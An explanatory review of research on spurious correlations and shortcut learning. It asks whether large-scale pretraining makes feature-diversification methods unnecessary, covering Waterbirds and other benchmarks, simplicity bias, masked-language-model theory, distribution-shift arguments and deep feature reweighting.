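# Whether large-scale pretraining removes the need for feature diversification

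## Shortcut features, pretraining and the two kinds of diversification

Feature diversification is a family of machine-learning methods that make a neural network, or a set of networks, learn or use more of the properties that predict a label than ordinary training would. Researchers developed these methods because networks trained by gradient descent (the standard procedure, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to lower its error) tend to rely on whichever predictive property is easiest to learn. That property may no longer predict the label when conditions change. But developers first train most networks now in use on very large and broad collections of text or images, so these networks may already have learned every property that a new task needs. If they have, and if they also use those properties, diversification is unnecessary. Researchers disagree about how far this is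 true.

### Birds and backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the example that most of this literature uses, a set of pictures named Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set they put 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background and 5% on the other one, which gives these counts, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list them:

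| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

(The same four numbers appear against different groups in Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the data, give the 56 to waterbirds on land, so the table above is the right way round.)

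The bird is the core feature here because it determines the label wherever the photograph comes from. The background is a spurious feature, or shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

A classifier that uses only the background, answering "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water, gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. These are the 3,498 landbirds on land and the 1,057 waterbirds on water. It gets the other 240 images wrong, which are all of the landbirds on water and all of the waterbirds on land. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the same rule is right on exactly half of the images.

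Average accuracy hides such failures, so researchers divide the data into groups. Each group contains the examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious feature; Waterbirds has four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all groups, and it is 0% for the background rule.

Ordinary training pays no attention to groups. Its name in the literature is empirical risk minimization, or ERM, and it looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

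$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is on input $x_i$ with label $y_i$. The 56 waterbirds on land contribute 1.2% of that average.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way, using an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It classified every training image correctly in all four groups, but on new images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The network had fitted all 56 waterbirds on land in the training set without learning a rule that works on new ones. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, it scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, which is hard to distinguish from how the background rule would score. The averages are high partly because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group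 by its share of the training set. Their remedy, group DRO, minimizes the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss, and with careful tuning it reached 91.4% on the worst group. However, it requires someone to label every training example with its group.

Three other benchmarks are common. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, with hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the spurious feature; the smallest group is 1,387 blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is that negation words such as "never" tend to appear with contradiction. In CivilComments, in the version that *WILDS* (2020) introduced, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity such as Muslim or female. In experiments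 by Sagawa and colleagues, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 41.1% on CelebA with a ResNet-50 and 65.7% on MultiNLI with BERT, an early pretrained language model.

For CivilComments, *WILDS* scores eight identities separately, while Hill and colleagues merge them into a single attribute, so figures from the two versions are not directly comparable. The correlation between label and attribute is much weaker than in Waterbirds. In the merged version, 16.4% of training comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest.

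These results all come from 2019 models, which are small by present standards, but they show that a pretrained model can still rely heavily on a shortcut.

### Simplicity bias

In the Waterbirds training set, the bird gives the right label on every image, apart from some mislabelled ones that Hill and colleagues mention, while the background gives it on only 95%. A procedure that selected the most predictive feature would therefore choose the bird.

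The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and neglect the others. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces the boundary between classes needs for a classifier using only that feature to perform as well as possible. Fewer pieces means a simpler feature. In the paper's informal example of telling swans from bears, colour separates nearly all of them with one straight cut but fails on polar bears, while shape almost always works but needs a more complicated boundary.

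In their best-known experiment, Shah and colleagues joined pairs of images, with a handwritten digit from MNIST on top and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 below. Images in one class combined a zero with an automobile, and images in the other combined a one with a truck. Either half is enough, or nearly enough, to tell the classes apart. A GoogLeNet trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. The researchers trained four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) on the joined images, then tested which half each network used by shuffling one half among the images so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs did not change it.

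The digit was a perfect predictor, so the networks could fit the training data without learning anything else. Shah and colleagues also tested a synthetic dataset in which the simple feature could yield at most 95% accuracy, like the background in Waterbirds, and several complex features could each yield 100%. Small fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature alone and stayed at about 95% on test data, although they reached 100% when Shah and colleagues removed that feature. A grid search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

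It is less clear how much of this carries over to natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use semi-synthetic datasets because features are easier to define there, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their conclusions hold more widely. The joined images are also an extreme case because the digit matches the label in every training example, a condition known as complete correlation. Under this condition, nothing in the data marks the digit as the shortcut and the vehicle as the intended feature, so the experimenter decides which is which.

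Shah and colleagues looked at what the networks predicted, which doesn't show whether the networks had also learned the features they ignored. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-20, without pretraining, on similar joined images, with digits on top and either other digits, items of clothing or CIFAR-10 vehicles below. When top and bottom were completely correlated, the network scored 0% on its worst group, as Shah's result would suggest. They then froze the network and fitted a new linear classifier to the features it computes just before its last layer, using images in which top and bottom no longer went together. The new classifier identified the neglected bottom half with high accuracy for the other digits and the clothing, but not for the vehicles. When the correlation in the original training images was 99% or 95%, it identified the bottom half in all three cases.

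So a feature can be there, inside the network, while the predictions ignore it. It can also really be missing.

### Pretraining and what comes after it

Pretraining means training a model on a large, broad dataset before adapting it to a particular task. A large pretrained model meant for adaptation to many tasks is a foundation model. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, use a notation that makes the options for adapting one easy to keep apart. They write a classifier as

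$$f(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$$

Here $g_B$ is nearly the whole network, with weights $B$. It turns the input $x$ into a vector of numbers, the representation. The last layer, or head, is $v$: it holds a weight for each of those numbers and adds up the weighted result. (With more than two classes there is one such set of weights per class.)

Pretraining is known to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. Kumar and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94% to 98% with pretraining on unlabelled ImageNet pictures. But after adaptation to CIFAR-10, the pretrained network was only 82% accurate on STL, another image collection. STL is out-of-distribution for that network, meaning that its pictures come from a different distribution than the training data.

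Linear probing is the lightest way to adapt a pretrained model. It keeps $B$ fixed and fits only $v$ on the new task. Full fine-tuning starts from the same $B$ but uses gradient descent to update both $B$ and $v$. Changing the representation in this way can improve a feature that pretraining captured poorly, but it can also damage one that pretraining captured well.

Last-layer retraining first trains the whole network on the task by ERM, then discards $v$ and fits a new one on data held out from the first stage. The second stage is plain logistic regression and takes little compute. When every group is equally represented in the held-out data, the procedure is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed. Linear probing also fits a linear head to a frozen representation, but one that has never been trained on the task.

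On Waterbirds, if some of the numbers in $g_B(x)$ track the bird and others track the background, retraining the head can produce a new $v$ that puts its weight on the numbers that track the bird. Retraining cannot do this if none of them track the bird.

### Diversifying the representation or the classifiers

People use "feature diversification" for two rather different things, and the case for each survives or fails separately.

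One kind of diversification adds more features to the representation $g_B$. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) train the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and concatenate the resulting representations. This helps little on the original task, but when the task or the distribution changes, the concatenated representation performs substantially better than that of a single network of equal total size. This suggests that the runs did not all learn the same features. A representation like this, which also contains features of little use for the training task, is called a rich representation.

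The other kind diversifies the classifiers. It keeps the representation fixed and trains several heads $v_1, v_2, \dots$ that all fit the training data using different features, in the hope that at least one relies on the core feature. DivDis and D-BAT, which train classifiers to disagree on unlabelled examples, are of this kind when the classifiers are heads on one pretrained network. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) similarly treats diversity in representation space and diversity in output space as separate problems.

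The difference matters because a head can use only the information in the representation. If two images differ only in the bird and $g_B$ maps both to the same vector, every head returns the same answer for both, regardless of its training, so using many diverse heads does not help distinguish them.

*An empirical study of task and feature correlations in the reuse of pre-trained models* (2025) examines a small version of this problem, in which Alice pretrains a small generalized linear model on her task and Bob reuses her representation for his. If the features Bob needs are uncorrelated with those Alice needs, her model leaves his out and no transfer is possible. Transfer becomes possible if enough of Bob's features are correlated with Alice's, even very weakly. In deeper networks, features that were no use to Alice can still survive to the last layer.

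Training more networks does not guarantee more features either. Shah and colleagues averaged the predictions of independently trained networks on their synthetic data, and the combination still used only the simplest feature. Zhang and Bottou joined representations instead of averaging predictions, and they used data in which no experimenter had designed the gap between simple and complex features, so the two findings can both be right. Together they suggest that different random seeds help when chance affects which features a network learns, and help much less when every network learns the same one.

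Both kinds of diversification also leave a choice to make. A rich representation still needs a head that puts weight on the added features, and a set of diverse heads needs a person or further data to determine which one to trust. When the features are completely correlated in the training images, those images can't settle the choice, because every candidate fits them equally well.

### Three questions

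Whether pretraining removes the need for feature diversification depends first on whether the pretrained representation contains the needed features. This can be tested as Kirichenko and colleagues did with their joined images, by freezing the network, fitting a linear head on data in which the shortcut no longer works, and measuring how well the head performs. If a needed feature is missing, diverse heads and last-layer retraining on that representation will both fail, and the representation itself has to be changed.

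Another question is whether ordinary adaptation uses those features by default. To test this, researchers fit the model to the unmodified task data, including the shortcut, by linear probing or full fine-tuning, and measure worst-group accuracy. High accuracy would mean that pretraining was enough. The ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues reached only 60.0% on Waterbirds, so pretraining was insufficient in that case.

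If the features are present but unused, fitting a new last layer can fix the problem in minutes. This requires examples in which the shortcut fails, and perhaps labels identifying those examples. The Waterbirds training set has 240 such images out of 4,795, and a training set in which the shortcut is completely correlated with the class has none.

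## The view that pretraining itself reduces shortcut reliance

The ResNet-50 that scored 60.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds was pretrained on ImageNet, so this amount of pretraining was not enough. A defender of pretraining can answer that the network needed more. Simplicity bias favours the features that are easiest to learn, and these depend on what the network can already compute. If enough pretraining made the core feature as easy to use as the shortcut, ordinary training would no longer favour the shortcut, and feature diversification would be unnecessary.

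### Predicting hidden words

Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, developed this argument for masked language modelling, the pretraining method behind BERT. The method hides some words in a text at random (15% in BERT's case) and trains the network to predict them from the rest.

Chiang splits each sentence into two features, the presence of certain words ($X_1$) and the context around them ($X_2$). Chiang assumes that $X_1$ predicts the label $Y$ with high but imperfect accuracy, while $X_2$ determines it completely. Hate-speech detection roughly fits these assumptions. Words such as "gay" are often more common in a training set's hateful comments, but whether a comment is hateful depends on the rest of the comment. $X_1$ has far fewer dimensions than $X_2$, so simplicity bias favours $X_1$, the shortcut.

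A masked language model that has learned its pretraining task perfectly can compute

$$\Pi = P(X_1 \mid X_2)$$

which is the probability of the word given its context. $\Pi$ depends only on the context, so a classifier that uses $\Pi$ is using the robust feature. Chiang's first theorem is that $\Pi$ is at least as informative about the label as the word itself:

$$I(\Pi; Y) \ge I(X_1; Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The reasoning is short. $\Pi$ contains everything that the context reveals about the word, so given $\Pi$, the word and the context are independent. The label is a function of the context, so given $\Pi$, the word is independent of the label too. Whatever the word reveals about the label must therefore already be in $\Pi$. (The printed proof uses a function of the word where the assumption supplies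 a function of the context, which would make $\Pi$ determine the label outright. The theorem doesn't need that.)

Suppose that half of all comments are hateful, and that an identity word fills the gap with probability 0.9 in every hateful context and 0.1 in every other context. Predicting the label from the word alone is then right 90% of the time, and the word carries 0.53 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1. $\Pi$ equals 0.9 for every hateful comment and 0.1 for every other one, so a threshold on $\Pi$ classifies every comment correctly. Real contexts are less uniform, and the theorem guarantees only that $\Pi$ is no worse than the word.

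An informative feature can still be hard to learn from, so Chiang proves a second theorem. It shows that some learning algorithm converges from $\Pi$ at least as fast as from $X_1$ and ends with a linear classifier whose expected loss is no higher. But the algorithm in the proof estimates averages from the training data, and Chiang concedes that no such theorem can prove that a deep network will rely on $\Pi$.

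There are two further gaps. First, in practice people fine-tune on sentences with no words hidden, so the network receives the shortcut word as input, though Chiang conjectures that the representation still contains $\Pi$. Second, the pretrained model also estimates probabilities for all the other words, and some of those estimates may depend on the shortcut word and predict the label better than $\Pi$ does.

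Chiang first tried the idea on synthetic data, with small linear networks and a shortcut that was right 96% of the time. In the setting with the most complicated robust feature, a two-layer network needed an average of 1,953 training steps to reach 100% accuracy from random weights, and 857 when Chiang had first trained its lower layer to predict the shortcut from the robust feature. When the shortcut was no better than chance, this pretraining made no real difference (392 steps without it and 407 with it).

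The tests on real text used hate-speech detection and named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. In named entity recognition, the names are the shortcut, because a model can memorise them instead of using the context. Chiang kept BERT's word embeddings frozen, reset every other layer, and pretrained only on the task's own training sentences, so these experiments test the masking objective and provide little evidence about scale. Chiang also deliberately biased the hate-speech data by keeping only the hateful comments that mention an identity, because on the full dataset the shortcut did little harm to a model without pretraining.

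The informative comparison is between two masking policies that hide the same number of words on average. One reveals randomly chosen words, and the other always reveals the shortcut words, so the network never learns to predict them.

| Pretraining | Harmless comments with an identity word marked hateful | F1 score on unfamiliar names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 38.7 |
| Masked, random words revealed | 25.7% | 56.5 |
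| Masked, shortcut words revealed | 32.5% | 53.2 |

Predicting the shortcut words helps, as the theory implies, but it accounts for only 6.8 of the 20.6 points gained in hate-speech detection and 3.3 of the 17.8 gained on names. Most of the gain came from something else about pretraining. A quarter of the harmless comments still got the wrong label. The argument also applies only to shortcuts that are particular words.

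### Generalizing from a few counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues had already proposed a different explanation in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). They suggested that pretrained models learn more from the rare training examples in which the shortcut fails.

They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text, about 160 GB. Besides the shortcut based on negation words, MultiNLI has one based on shared words. When the second sentence repeats the words of the first, the first usually implies the second. HANS is a test set built to include cases where this rule fails. In one example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists".

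Without pretraining, the BERT architecture scored 49.9% on HANS, about the same as guessing. With pretraining it scored 62.5%, and the larger version of BERT scored 71.4%. The two sizes of RoBERTa scored 74.1% and 77.1%. Tu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning for all of these results, but ran it for 20 passes through the data instead of the usual three or four. Earlier work with the smaller BERT had reported only 53.8%. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples levels off after about three passes, while accuracy on HANS keeps rising until about the tenth, so anyone who ends training when validation accuracy levels off will lose much of the benefit.

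MultiNLI does contain counterexamples. In 727 of its 393,000 training pairs, every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the second doesn't follow from it. To test whether these mattered, Tu and colleagues removed pairs without entailment from the training data, starting with those with the most word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to chance and no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause a comparable drop. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the other models.

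Pretraining helped much less with paraphrase detection. The training set consists of question pairs from the website Quora, and the test set, PAWS, contains pairs with the same words in a different order and a different meaning. BERT without pretraining scored 40.6%, and the pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6%. The Quora data has only 247 counterexamples in 364,000 pairs, and they are harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on examples from the two test sets, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but on PAWS the models struggled to reach 90% with nearly 12,000 examples. The number of counterexamples needed therefore depends on how difficult the core feature is, and cannot be inferred from the size of the model.

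Tu and colleagues partly made up for the shortage by training on several related datasets at once, which raised BERT's PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. Most of that gain disappeared when they removed 228 counterexamples from the Quora data, which lowered the score to 38.2%. Removing 228 random examples instead lowered it to 44.3%.

Pretraining has improved since BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI for linear probes on DeBERTa-v3 than for linear probes on BERT.

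For images, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, obtained what is probably the best single result for the view that more pretraining is the answer. They fine-tuned networks on Waterbirds by ERM and varied the pretraining data between ImageNet-1k, with 1.3 million images, and ImageNet-21k, with 12.8 million by their count. Some of the networks were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The others were convolutional networks of the ResNet type. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

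| Network (parameters) | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base (86M) | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| Transformer, small (22M) | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, tiny (6M) | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Convolutional, R50x3 (211M) | 60.3% | 80.5% |
| Convolutional, R101x1 (43M) | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| Convolutional, R50x1 (24M) | 63.5% | 75.1% |

Sagawa and colleagues needed group labels for every training image to reach 91.4%, and the base transformer came within about two points of that without any. Like Sagawa's ResNet-50, it classified every training image correctly, but unlike the ResNet-50, it generalized from the 56 waterbirds on land to new ones. The transformers' gain is not purely an effect of the data, because the ImageNet-1k versions were also pretrained with different data augmentation. Still, every convolutional network improved too, by 11 to 20 points.

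The advantage again depends on counterexamples. Ghosal and colleagues removed increasing shares of the waterbirds on land before fine-tuning. With 90% of them gone, which leaves five or six images, the smallest convolutional network was close to chance. The small transformer also lost accuracy, but more gradually. Even with the full training set, pretraining leaves some room for other methods to help. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) introduces a debiasing method, Evidential Alignment, that improved group robustness on Waterbirds for base-size transformers with either kind of pretraining.

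### Poor extrapolation and dataset bias

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) make the main objection in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They argue that pretraining helps a model extrapolate but does not correct bias in its training data. When conditions change, a model may fail because it has to extrapolate to inputs unlike any it was trained on, such as photographs taken at night when all the training photographs show daylight. It may also fail on familiar kinds of input because its training data are biased, as when 90% of cats appear indoors and 90% of dogs outdoors.

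A shift is in-support if every input that could come up under the new conditions could reasonably have come up in training. Reversing the proportions of indoor and outdoor cats is in-support because outdoor cats were in the training data, though they were rare. A change from day to night is out-of-support if the training data had no night scenes.

Their theory concerns logistic regression, where pretraining enters only through the initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$. Suppose that all the training inputs lie in a subspace $W_{\text{ref}}$ of the space of possible inputs, meaning that some directions never vary in training. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the gradient of the loss is

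$$\nabla L(w) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \frac{y}{1+e^{\,y\,w^\top x}}\; x$$

This is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in $W_{\text{ref}}$ as well. Gradient descent therefore never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to $W_{\text{ref}}$. Inside $W_{\text{ref}}$ the loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. The final weights are

$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

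The first term depends only on the training data, and the second depends only on the initial weights. The second term is zero for any input inside $W_{\text{ref}}$, so two models with different pretraining give identical answers there. If the training data make a shortcut useful for those inputs, both models will use it equally.

This argument is clean, but it treats the features as fixed, as they are in logistic regression. In a deep network, pretraining changes the representation, and with it how easily the last layer can use each feature. Chiang's argument depends on that change. The theorem also requires the loss to have a minimum. No minimum exists when a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, because larger weights then always lower the loss. Networks that fit every training image are closer to that case. The theorem is better treated as a source of a hypothesis,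 as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do, with the experiments providing the evidence.

The experiments measure effective robustness. Models trained from scratch usually show a tight relationship between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on the shifted one, so the first predicts the second. The effective robustness of a model $M$ is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

$$\text{ER}(M) = \text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(M) - \widehat{\text{Acc}}_{\text{shift}}(M)$$

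Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers, one of them CLIP, which learned from image-caption pairs, under four shifts they built from ImageNet. In one of the two in-support shifts, half of the training images had a colour tint specific to their class, and the test images had none. In the other, the classes that were common in training were rare at test time, and vice versa. The two out-of-support shifts added random tints or turned the images upside down at test time only. Effective robustness was substantial on the out-of-support shifts and close to zero on the in-support ones. Kumar and colleagues had proposed linear probing before full fine-tuning to limit the damage to pretrained features, but this made no difference to the in-support result.

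Results on natural data were similar but less conclusive. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to divide collections of sketches and artistic renditions into two groups, images that could pass for ImageNet photographs and images that could not. Across 55 pretrained models, effective robustness was much higher on the second group. However, only 162 of about 51,000 sketches fell into the first group. On ImageNet-V2, a third collection that closely resembles ImageNet, no pretrained model gained more than 1.80 points, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs.

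By this definition Waterbirds is in-support, since all four combinations of bird and background occur in training, but more pretraining still doubled the base transformer's worst-group accuracy. Some of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. Ghosal and colleagues report worst-group accuracy itself, while effective robustness subtracts the worst-group accuracy that a model trained from scratch would have at the same overall accuracy. If pretraining makes a network better at recognising birds in general, its worst-group accuracy rises without any gain in effective robustness, though the improvement is still useful to someone deploying the classifier.

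The scarcity of counterexamples probably explains some of the rest. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the tint bias, they found one exception to their rule. Pretrained models showed some effective robustness when 90% of training images had a class-specific tint. They suggest that a shift is nearly out-of-support when counterexamples are so rare, and that pretraining then helps the model extrapolate from the few there are. They interpret the results of Tu and colleagues the same way. Waterbirds, where counterexamples are also scarce, looks like another nearly out-of-support case.

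When the correlation is complete, the shift is fully out-of-support, and in theory pretraining can help but is not guaranteed to. The evidence is mixed. Tu's language models fell to chance accuracy on HANS once the counterexamples were removed. But *$A^2$* (2026) includes a test on cats and dogs in which every training cat was indoors and every training dog outdoors, with the pairing reversed at test time. The worst-group accuracy of DINOv2, a family of image models pretrained without labels, rose from 56.0% with 21 million parameters to 68.2% with 86 million and 79.2% with 300 million, then dropped slightly to 76.8% with 1.1 billion. A classifier that used only the setting would have scored zero. The training images gave no basis for choosing the animal over the setting, so the preference for the animal must have come from pretraining.

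Other tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the distinction. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares pretrained models with models trained from scratch under several kinds of shift. It finds that spurious correlation is significantly harder than the other kinds, even when two of those occur together. Pretraining raised a ResNet-18 from 62.4% to 81.5% on datasets with controlled shifts, but only from 53.9% to 61.6% on real-world datasets.

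Bias in fine-tuning data still affects language models that have had far more pretraining than BERT. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 models on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious correlation. The higher level often, but not always, reduced performance. On one instruction-following task, after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, average accuracy fell modestly, from 40.1% to 37.1%. The 70-billion-parameter model lost 4.2 points, compared with 1.6 for the 3-billion one. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same premise as Cohen-Wang and colleagues, that gradient updates cannot separate what causes the label from what merely accompanies it.

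Pretraining can also add shortcuts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Salman and others in which a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls in the picture, while a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch was mostly unaffected by them. Tennis balls are an ImageNet class but have no role in CIFAR-10.

### Fine-tuning on a small debiased set

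If pretraining already enables a model to extrapolate, the fine-tuning data need not be large or varied, and a small set is easier to clean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on hair colour in CelebA. They took photographs of women and used an image-editing model to change only the hair colour, from blond to dark or the reverse. The new training set contained each photograph and its edited copy, so age, hairstyle and every other attribute had the same distribution in both classes, and gender was constant.

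CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA showed very little effective robustness. The same model fine-tuned on 64 images from the edited set had high accuracy and high effective robustness. It also generalized better than models trained from scratch to men, who were not in the set. Training from scratch on the edited set also improved robustness, but it took many more images to reach comparable accuracy. Fine-tuning CLIP on a simpler set of 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also worked, but less well.

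The method takes somewhat more work than the figure of 64 suggests. To choose the learning rate, Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged results over 32 such sets, drawn from a pool of 16,000 original and edited images. Whoever builds the set must also know what the label should depend on and be able to change it without changing anything else. This is fairly easy for hair colour but would be much harder for a tumour on a tissue slide.

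When a clean set is unavailable, pretraining can still be combined with a method that corrects bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, where the model had to handle both later years and under-represented regions. They found that CLIP pretraining and DFR each improved effective robustness, and that using both improved it most. Pretraining and DFR corrected errors on largely different images, and the combination corrected most of the errors in each group.

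## The view that only the last layer needs retraining

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used DFR to correct errors that remained after pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues, who proposed DFR, go further and argue that ERM usually learns the core feature even when the training data contain a strong shortcut. On their account, the model fails because its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. They write that ERM representations "even without seeing any minority group examples are sufficient" for the best results on the usual benchmarks. If so, retraining the last layer is enough, and there is no need to diversify the representation.

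This claim is only about ERM, but nearly all the networks used to support it were pretrained, so it is not easy to tell whether the features came from ERM or from pretraining.

### Birds on a grey background

Kirichenko and colleagues built several versions of Waterbirds from the same birds and backgrounds, varying the share of training images in which bird and background match. They used ERM to train an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each version, then tested each model on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds pasted onto plain grey backgrounds.

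| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

(The grey column is a slightly easier test, because without backgrounds the only groups left are the two kinds of bird.)

The network that scored 73.8% reached 93.7% without retraining once the background was removed, so its last layer must already have given the bird substantial weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a class on a whole image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the bird adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a land background subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the image as "landbird", though it would have classified the same bird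 correctly on a grey background.

They also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% when bird and background matched in 95% of the training images, and 36.1% when they matched in all of them. Both networks scored about 93% on backgrounds without birds. Either feature therefore interferes when it correlates with the label. This network is not biased towards backgrounds as such, and it is hard to maintain that the background is much the simpler feature.

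### How deep feature reweighting works

DFR follows directly from this picture, since a new last layer can shrink the shortcut's part of the sum. In full, the steps are:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the full training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer. Run the held-out examples through the rest of the network, store their representations, and rescale each number in them to mean zero and standard deviation one.
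3. Draw a balanced subset of the held-out data by keeping all of the smallest group and equally many random examples from every other group.
4. Fit a logistic regression on that subset, with an $\ell_1$ penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets, and average the ten sets of weights.

With two classes, labels $y = \pm 1$ and $m$ examples in the subset, the fourth step finds

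$$\hat v = \arg\min_{v}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\left(1+e^{-y_i\, v^\top g_B(x_i)}\right) + \alpha \lVert v \rVert_1$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, and it drives the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. The penalty matters because the held-out sets are small. Waterbirds has 133 held-out waterbirds on each background, so a balanced subset has 532 images, while a ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 numbers. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. On CelebA, averaging three fits raised it from 85% to 88.6%.

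Only $\alpha$ is left to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fit on half of the held-out data, pick the $\alpha$ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refit on all of it.

### Results on the benchmarks

The image results below are for a ResNet-50 and the text results for BERT, both pretrained. Kirichenko and colleagues used the version of CivilComments that scores eight identities separately.

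| | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR matches group DRO on most of these datasets, using group labels only for the held-out examples. The comparison isn't quite even, because DFR fits weights to those examples while group DRO uses them only for tuning. The gains on the two text datasets are smaller. Average accuracy falls by four or five points on three of the four datasets. This is expected, because the average weights groups by their training proportions, under which the shortcut is useful.

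ERM's worst-group accuracy depends heavily on training details. Across eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and augmentation on Waterbirds, it ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. After DFR, the same eight networks scored between 88.0% and 93.1%, so most of the variation was evidently in the last layer.

In a more direct test of the claim, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the ERM stage. On Waterbirds, the network trained without the 240 images in which bird and background don't match, and its worst-group accuracy was 31.9%. Fitting a new last layer on a balanced subset of the original training data raised this to 89.9%. The subset had only 224 images, because the smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56. The same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA and from 8.4% to 66.5% on CivilComments.

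On CelebA, leaving the minority group out of the first stage gives 89.0%, compared with 80.7% when the group is included in both stages, even though the network was trained on less data. The paper's explanation is that a network represents examples it has already fitted differently from new examples of the same group, so a last layer fitted to those representations is given different ones at test time. This is why DFR uses held-out data.

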